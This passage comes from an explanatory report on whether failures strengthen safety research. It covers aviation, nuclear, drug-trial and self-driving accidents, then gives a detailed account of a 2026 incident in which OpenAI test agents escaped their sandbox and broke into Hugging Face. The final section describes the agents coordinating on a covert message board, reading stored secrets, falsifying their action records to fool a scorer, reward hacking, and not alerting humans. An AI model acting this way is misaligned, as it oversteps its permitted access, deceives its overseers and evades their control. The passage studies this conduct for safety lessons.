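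The European Medicines Agency adopted the approach in a 2007 guideline. It also told researchers to leave enough time between the first volunteers to see how each one reacts. If the trial had followed both rules, one man would have received a much smaller dose while the others waited. Few responses to any failure have addressed its cause so directly. The drawback of a lower starting dose is that a trial needs more steps to reach a useful dose, and the first patients in a cancer trial may receive too little to help them.

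TeGenero became insolvent within four months, but Thomas Hünig, the University of Würzburg immunologist whose research had led to TGN1412, kept studying the drug and helped develop a blood test that could reveal the reaction in advance. A Russian-backed company acquired the drug and began testing it in people again around 2011, at about a thousandth of the London dose, without a repeat of the disaster. Antibody research as a whole continued to grow.

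The European Medicines Agency's guideline covered the first dose of a drug better than later ones. In January 2016, volunteers in a trial at Rennes in France took repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, a drug intended for pain and other conditions. Earlier groups had taken smaller amounts safely. After one man in the group receiving the highest repeated dose went into hospital, staff gave the remaining volunteers another dose the next morning. He died, and several others had neurological injuries. In 2017 the agency revised the guideline to cover in much more detail how researchers should raise doses and when they should stop. Both had also been among the weaknesses of Gelsinger's trial.

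### Uber and Cruise, 2018 and 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away and could easily have stopped.

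The software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It could classify people as pedestrians only if they were near a crossing. When it finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second before slowing, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving.

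The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked but had been watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and Arizona's lack of oversight as contributing factors. Uber had no separate safety division, and some months earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

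Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people there. When it resumed, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's braking system on, removed the delay and appointed staff to manage safety. These measures addressed almost everything that had led to the crash. Investors still backed the programme, and in April 2019 Toyota, Denso and SoftBank agreed to put in $1 billion. But the programme was still losing money heavily, and in December 2020 Uber transferred it to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Most of the staff received offers to move to Aurora.

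Federal rules changed less than Uber did. The NTSB wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require safety assessments from companies before testing and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA kept them voluntary. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated cars, which gave it data but no way to stop an unsafe test beforehand.

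Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, broke this reporting order two years later. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour and seriously injuring her.

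Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw the video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented what they could do.

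A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof of a deliberate plan to mislead. Cruise later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty.

Cruise corrected the software quickly. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after a crash like this one. The software fault therefore did not destroy the company. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it dismissed nine senior managers and cut about 900 jobs, a quarter of the total. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It dismissed about half of the remaining staff and moved most of the rest to driver assistance for ordinary cars.

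General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons, and both were real pressures. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable accident. But Cruise had been expanding rapidly until the crash, and losing its permits left it with no driverless service while its main competitor, Google's sister company Waymo, continued to grow.

The industry is now much larger than it was before either accident. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion and was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its own researchers reported that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Aurora, which took over Uber's programme, began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025, and Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars. New faults still appear,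 and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Self-driving cars recovered faster than gene therapy. A likely reason is that a competitor was already carrying passengers when each accident happened, so investors and cities could blame the company instead of the technology.

### Where the knowledge went

Organisations outside the failed firm continued the safety work after three of these failures, so the research did not end when the firm declined. Farnborough continued it after the Comet failures, INPO after Three Mile Island, and British government laboratories after TGN1412. Uber's engineers took much of what they knew to Aurora, and Cruise's engineers took much of what they knew to General Motors. The official findings are public, but what the engineers took with them became private to those companies.

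These famous failures were investigated unusually well, so they probably make learning from failure look more common than it is. The technologies also differ from one another and from AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that such comparisons can be useful despite the differences, partly because it helps to know which policies would not transfer.

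| Failure | What happened to safety knowledge | What happened to the firm or industry | Did the response meet the failure mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Grew: whole-cabin fatigue tests and fail-safe design | De Havilland lost the jet airliner market; the industry grew | Yes, though fatigue failures continued elsewhere |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Grew: shared fault reports, better training, wider use of risk assessment | Orders for reactors had already collapsed and did not recover | Largely; the regulator's structure changed little |
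| TGN1412, 2006 | Grew: a new way to choose first doses and better laboratory tests | TeGenero became insolvent; antibody research grew | Yes for first doses; later doses needed another revision |
| Uber, 2018 | Grew at Uber, and a detailed public investigation helped others | Uber gave up its programme; the industry grew | Yes at Uber; federal safety assessments stayed voluntary |
| Cruise, 2023 | Grew a little: a software correction and published findings | General Motors closed the robotaxi service; the industry grew | Yes for the software; penalties followed for the false report |

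## What do studies of many accidents show?

Companies usually do more safety work after a serious failure, according to statistical studies of medical scanners and drugs. It is less certain how long they keep it up, or whether the extra work makes later failures rarer. Most of the evidence comes from industries that already had products people relied on, so it may be too optimistic for a technology as young as gene therapy was in 1999.

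### Does safety work increase?

In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed the settings on a computed tomography (CT) scanner. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

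Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the episode to test whether public alarm changes what companies invent. They took American patents on X-ray and CT devices filed between 2005 and 2015, which the patent office sorts into 140 categories. Eight categories concerned reducing radiation risk, for example by shielding patients or controlling exposure. The other 132 served as a comparison. Galasso and Luo then used a method called difference-in-differences:

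*effect = change in safety patents − change in other scanner patents*

Anything that affected all scanner patents equally, such as a recession, should cancel out. Without the scandal, each safety category would have averaged an estimated 1.63 patents a year after 2009. It averaged 1.78 more, an increase of about 110%, while patenting in the other categories stayed roughly level. In terms of the accounting identity, the share of effort spent on safety rose and the total did not fall, so the amount of safety work grew.

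The main weakness is the small number of safety patents, only 234. The difference also did not become statistically significant until 2013. Fear of radiation might have discouraged other scanner patents too, which would make the increase in safety patents look too large. Galasso and Luo therefore tried more distant comparisons, such as ultrasound devices and medical implants, and found increases of 56% to 87%. When they also left out every company that patented in both groups, the increase was 36%. The effect looks fairly certain to be positive, but its size is still unclear.

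Some of the improvements were simple, such as displaying the dose and warning staff when it was too high. These addressed what had gone wrong at Cedars-Sinai. Others reduced the radiation that a scan needed. Engineers had known since the 1970s that a computer could start with a guess at the image and refine it repeatedly, but this took about 45 minutes for each slice of the body, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. After the scandal, manufacturers invested heavily in this slower method, which could cut the dose by up to 90%. The FDA had recommended only the simpler features, so regulation can't fully explain the change.

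Customers can probably use a technology less while paying more to make it safe. High-dose radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other scans, but hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. CT also remained widely used. American hospitals performed about 62 million CT scans in 2006, and the Radiological Society of North America's *Dose Exposure vs. Diagnostic Accuracy* now gives a figure of about 74 million a year.

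Studies of other failures are less encouraging. Galasso and Luo cite work by Ball and colleagues, who found that recalls of medical devices reduced innovation at the company responsible and increased it at rivals. Krieger and colleagues found the reverse for drugs withdrawn from the market. The company responsible added research projects, mostly by buying them, while its rivals cut back. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that when outside suppliers of plastics for medical implants faced a greater risk of lawsuits, they restricted sales, and innovation in implants fell sharply.

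Galasso and Luo offer a theory that could explain some of these differences. A scare increases demand for safer products and reduces demand for riskier ones, so companies do more research on safer products and less on riskier ones. If existing products are much less safe than current science allows, the increase in research will probably be larger than the decrease. If they are already almost as safe as science allows, the scare will mostly discourage research. CT manufacturers had much room to improve and a known method for doing so.

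### How long does the caution last?

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and on other goals. They developed the theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tested it on companies that introduced FDA-approved drugs between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error. A serious error could mean withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get one approved, or having to add a boxed warning to a label.

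After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution faded over time. UT Austin News lists reasons organisations forget, including staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods when nothing goes wrong. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company could be equally good at safety and its other goals at the same time.

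Drug tests and journal articles are only indirect signs of safety research. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, a company that still wants to sell it may have to test it further, whether or not anyone there has become more cautious. A withdrawn drug also costs its maker income that might have paid for new inventions. These effects could produce much of the same pattern without any learning or forgetting. Eight years is also a short time to watch a company go through the whole cycle more than once.

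The scanner manufacturers don't fit the pattern well. Their lead in safety patents was still growing several years after the scandal, and the use of high-radiation scans had not recovered by 2017. This may be because safety had become something they could sell. A radiologist at a Minnesota imaging centre called its low-dose scanner "a real selling point". A drug company that runs extra trials after a boxed warning may have nothing comparable to advertise.

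*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* (2024) turns the theory of Haunschild and colleagues into a simulation. The results suggest that the delay before an organisation responds to one error affects how well it learns in later cycles. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so this finding still needs to be tested on real companies.

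### Do later failures become rarer?

More safety work doesn't necessarily make a product safer. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tried to measure the results directly using rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. They used logistic regression to estimate how a launch's chance of success changed with the organisation's past successes and failures.

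Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes brought little improvement. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, after three years they would keep about 70% of the lessons from failures and only 4% of those from successes.

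The studies found that organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, so NASA did little to investigate. A few months later foam struck Columbia, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. The inquiry that followed recommended 29 changes.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) uses invented data to demonstrate a serious flaw in the method used in this research. It lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that use the method, which predicts each outcome from two running totals, one of past successes and one of past failures. Suppose that a rocket's launches succeed or fail purely by chance, and that the 60th and 150th fail. The total of failures stays at zero while successes climb to 59, just before the first failure. It then stays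 at one while successes climb from 59 to 148, just before the second.

Only a failure can end such a run, so within each run the rocket always fails when its total of successes is highest. The method therefore estimates that successes make failure more likely. Because the rocket isn't failing more often over time, this has to be offset by an estimate that past failures make failure less likely. The result looks like learning, even though the outcomes are due only to chance. The usual tests of statistical significance don't reveal the mistake, because they are unreliable for running totals of this kind.

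Bennett and Snyder tried the same method on 41,704 liver transplants, and it seemed to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large. They then used a simpler test on about 111,600 transplants, checking whether a patient was less likely to die if the previous patient at that hospital had died within a day of surgery. The risk was about 70% higher, although the estimate was imprecise. They found no direct evidence of learning.

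Bennett and Snyder point out that this doesn't refute Madsen and Desai, since individual studies vary the method in ways that may reduce the problem. The transplant test also counted experience from no more than the previous ten operations, so it could miss lessons that take a year to work out. But the rocket study is still weaker evidence than its precise percentages suggest. Its finding about success calls for particular caution, because the flaw would make organizations in any industry appear to learn little from success.

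People who work on rockets are less optimistic. According to an article in The Space Review, investigators are usually very good at finding out why a launch failed, but engineers have trouble applying the lesson elsewhere. After one failure involving damaged wiring, teams inspected other boosters, ran tests and developed special tools to protect the wires, but the same problem happened again twelve years later.

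### When do governments learn?

Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), compares aviation security, the attacks of 11 September 2001, earthquakes and hurricanes. Birkland counts a new policy as learning only if officials took new information from the event and deliberately used it to design something better. Birkland (2013), in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts the responses into five patterns:

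| Response to the disaster | Birkland's example |
|---|---|
| Officials change policy with almost no investigation | The Patriot Act, passed soon after 11 September |
| Investigators state the obvious or protect officials | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
| Officials change policy in ways that have little to do with the investigation | The Department of Homeland Security, launched two days before the 11 September commission |
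| A thorough investigation leads to no change | Some aviation safety investigations |
| A thorough investigation leads to changes based on its findings | The Columbia inquiry, after which NASA inspected heat shields more closely |

Only the last of these is learning in the full sense. Birkland calls the reports produced in the first three "fantasy learning documents", and thinks real learning is uncommon. A disaster gives people a chance to promote policies they already wanted, and a quick response leaves little time to discover that the cause was something else.

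Birkland also counted stories in the New York Times from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 stories about hurricanes appeared when there was no current storm, while 210 of the 345 about earthquakes appeared when there had been no recent earthquake. Many of those 210 discussed future threats or the science. Despite this coverage, Birkland found that earthquake planning was still poor outside California.

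A disaster may do little to shift spending towards prevention. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the main US federal grant programme for preventing damage from natural disasters received less than 2% as much money as general disaster relief. In 1997 the federal emergency agency, FEMA, created Project Impact to help communities prepare. When an earthquake hit the Seattle area in 2001, supporters credited the project with limiting the damage there. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective. According to Downs, programmes created in response to public alarm usually survive. Project Impact, however, had begun as an initiative of FEMA's director and had no law to protect it.

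Birkland's comparison rests on judgement, which is its chief weakness. Another scholar might put some of the disasters in a different row, and Birkland's summary doesn't give the number in each. Birkland's proposed conditions for policy change, which include media attention, public concern, organised advocates and existing policy ideas, have the same weakness. They are plausible, but a few well-known cases can't show how much each one matters.

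### Two arguments about AI

Two papers published in 2026 apply this kind of history to AI. Both argue from cases, and neither estimates the effect of anything.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list lessons from past disasters that they think the computing industry has not learned. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases.) They argue that people often knew about the danger beforehand but had financial or organisational reasons not to act. They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

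One example is a healthcare algorithm that helped choose which patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. American hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure of illness would cause it.

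Kroll and colleagues count alignment research as work on one component, the model, and say that such work cannot make a system safe by itself, though they accept that good components are necessary. Their warning is fair, but technical research on components has also prevented a good deal of harm. The Comet's successors needed better fuselages as well as better managers, and the scanner manufacturers reduced radiation doses mainly by changing software.

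*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines how people gradually come to accept warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the fatal launch, those who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

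Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Pressure to produce makes safety checks look like obstacles. Past success gives false reassurance. Information about danger gets stuck in one part of an organisation. Regulators become too close to the companies they oversee, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The researchers argue that all four mechanisms are present at the companies developing the most capable AI.

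Both papers study cases chosen because a disaster happened. Many organisations that never have a disaster probably also work under pressure and ignore some warnings, so the cases can't show how much these habits raise the risk. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the signs they see at AI companies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions.

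Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether AI companies are learning or letting standards slip, based on how the companies revise their published safety policies. If they are learning, the revisions should follow new evidence about risks. If standards are slipping, the revisions should follow competitors' releases and become more permissive. Researchers could test this with documents that are already public. Barkett and colleagues also warn that a large AI failure might be too hard to reconstruct for anyone to learn much from it.

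### Conditions that seem to decide the direction

These studies and the earlier cases suggest five conditions that help determine whether a failure strengthens safety research or drives it away. No study has tested all five together.

Continued demand for the technology is the best-supported explanation for why safety research continues after a failure. Hospitals still needed CT scanners after 2009, so manufacturers could recover the cost of making them safer, and Galasso and Luo measured the changes in both demand and invention. Gene therapy had no established product to sustain it. But demand is not always enough. Innovation in implants fell because suppliers withdrew, even though patients still needed the implants.

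It also helps if investigators can find the cause. Individual cases support this well, though nobody has compared a large number of explained and unexplained failures. Reporters made clear from the start that hospital staff had used the wrong settings on the scanners, and Galasso and Luo think this may be partly why the manufacturers suffered so little. Knowing the cause is more useful when a remedy is available. The scanner manufacturers had one from the 1970s, while gene therapy researchers needed years to redesign their vectors.

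An independent investigator plausibly helps, but the evidence for this is weaker. Birkland's best example of learning followed a special inquiry, and government scientists found the cause of the Comet crashes after the manufacturer had missed it. But these are selected cases, and in Birkland's fourth pattern even a thorough investigation may change nothing. The utilities' own institute also did useful work after Three Mile Island, so independence may matter less when companies have a strong reason to find each other's faults.

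The benefit to safety research probably spreads to rivals when they can use the evidence from a failure. Siemens and Philips, whose scanners were not involved in the overdoses, also increased their work on radiation safety, and the industry association turned some of the lessons into common standards. But the studies of recalls and drug withdrawals found opposite effects on rivals, and neither result shows how much access to evidence mattered. For now, the idea that access matters is mostly conjecture, supported by a few cases such as the Comet.

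The idea that researchers must be able to stay is also conjecture. Haunschild and colleagues' work suggests that organisations forget when staff leave. Desai also warns, in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), that managers who dismiss people after a failure may waste the chance to learn from it. But these claims are about organisations, and a scientist who leaves one company may take the lesson to another, as Uber's engineers did when they moved to Aurora. To test the idea, someone would have to follow individual researchers for years after a failure and compare them with similar researchers in a field that had not had one.

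## What went wrong in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, and who had been warned?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran each attempt as a separate agent, a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. It intended each agent to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Hundreds of agents instead reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get help passing the test.

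The ExploitGym test has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents got out of the test environment through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They got into Hugging Face using login credentials left exposed online and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

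### The missed warnings

The behaviour first appeared in training, about two months earlier. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it had no way to reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. CyberScoop reports that the agent kept going and tried to fetch the files through the internal software service. The attempt failed but left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

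OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions before the intrusion when staff saw part of what was happening. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

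The agents then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found evidence of an administrator-level break-in. The responders blocked the route they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board. De Havilland made a similar mistake with the Comet after the Elba crash.

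The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although two groups of OpenAI staff had already seen it. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

OpenAI may also have received a more general warning. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that people had told the company its way of training models might lead to one breaking out and hacking other systems. Earlier tests had shown models escaping their environments and attempting real damage. The weight the warning deserves depends on who gave it and how specific it was.

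The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 July to 13 July, when the company locked the agents out. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July blaming an autonomous AI system, but it could not identify the model behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI began to investigate its own agents only after a new security alert on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, it linked them to the attack and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

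During those nine days, agents also moved through OpenAI's own network. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### The scale and the harm

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

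Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main period of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some coordinated the others by giving them assignments, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest.

The harm was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected servers and replace its credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked their requests, so they instead used a model that anyone can download and run.

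Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face's defences did little to prevent damage, because the agents had obtained credentials powerful enough to cause it. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that a key could delete running servers and concluded that using it would be too risky. A model trained differently, or looking for something else, might have used the key.

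### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for information that would help them fool an automated scorer, and that early reports of an attempt to steal the test's answers were mostly wrong. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

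The evidence comes partly from each agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons through a task. The reviewers had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two aims often overlapped, and the reviewers did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

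Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified entries, although all those the reviewers found were small tests. In their reasoning about these entries, the agents focused on tricking the automated scorer and seldom mentioned deceiving people.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that breaking into Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent noted this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

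### Limits of the outside review

The review's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later activity inside the company. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the company had responded to the warnings. The review therefore gives no independent evidence about why staff failed to act.

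The investigators also could not run the research model that caused most of the trouble, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either. Unlike the Farnborough engineers, who reproduced the Comet's failure, the investigators could only read records of what the agents had done, so they couldn't test whether the model would have behaved differently with, for example, a solvable task or clearer instructions.

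The reviewers also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

On their second visit, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They revised their account substantially after OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. To check the new set's coverage, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. The results suggested that the agents in the new set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The figures for the scale of the attack are therefore fairly reliable, though the explanations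 of why agents joined it are less so.

OpenAI paid no fee but provided about $400,000 of free access to its models, and it could remove confidential information from the published review. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

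Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting investigators at all, but fairly object that a company with a great deal at stake chose them and decided what they could see. The British government, by contrast, did not let De Havilland choose who investigated the Comet. METR itself wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In at least one other attempt to reconstruct the attack from outside, researchers at Parse published a technical account on 25 September, according to the AI Incident Database.

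### Was it a failure of alignment?

OpenAI's main explanation is that its models pursued their goal in ways nobody intended. It attributes much of this to reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward without doing the task as its designers meant. During training, for instance, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Training strengthens rewarded behaviour, so this made similar break-ins more likely.

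OpenAI went back over its records and found that both this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that helped produce the research model. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of exercises in which it had taught models to work together. This account is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis because training was outside the scope of the review.

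There is better evidence that impossible tasks played a part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

Agents with more capacity to reason were also more likely to join the board, so difficulty may not explain all of this gap. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent got it.

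Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, rejected the idea that the models had run amok. Scientific American describes the agent as having pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. Alignment researchers have long worried about this behavior, because a model that will do almost anything to finish a task can cause harm without being malicious.

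### Was it a failure of security?

Others see a more ordinary problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and monitoring credentials, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need access to the service through which they escaped.

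OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. It gave agents access to the shared service because some tasks required them to install software. But the company was testing the models' ability to find unknown flaws, so it had good reason to expect them to find some. A sandbox with no connection to a shared service would have left them much less to exploit.

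Monitoring was weak too. OpenAI had a system that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company has since extended it, and says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring. However, the alert of 27 June shows that even an ordinary security tool could detect the agents.

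In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to saying that the AI went rogue, because this takes some of the blame off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," Cools said. That is true, and the language matters. Cools also said that the AI followed the instructions in its prompt, which is harder to accept because, according to Wijk and colleagues, those instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

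An experiment OpenAI ran after the incident supports both the alignment and the security explanations. The company repeated the test with the software and standing instructions from its public products, and the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The result shows that these restraints, which OpenAI had left out of the original test, can make a large difference, and that the models were still inclined to break in without them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Live Science likewise blames both the models' autonomy and OpenAI's failure to contain them.

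### Was it a failure of the organisation?

Sabin writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Jackson and Ford make the same criticism, and OpenAI's own timeline supports it. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because by then responders had found both the message board and the agents' route into the network. In late May and early July, however, different people each had part of the information. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar problem before Three Mile Island.

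OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had stopped the tests on 27 June and found out why the agents were communicating. Stopping the tests for a few days would not have been enough, as the pause after 5 July showed.

Similar incidents elsewhere suggest that OpenAI's management can't be the whole explanation. Shared methods of training and testing models probably contributed too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Sabin reports. OpenAI had further incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular. It said these were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results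 or acted against their users' intentions, though far fewer involved an attack on another company.

The three explanations are compatible. Models inclined to break out would have done little harm in a secure sandbox, and staff could have stopped the tests in June despite the faults in the models and the sandbox.

### The causes

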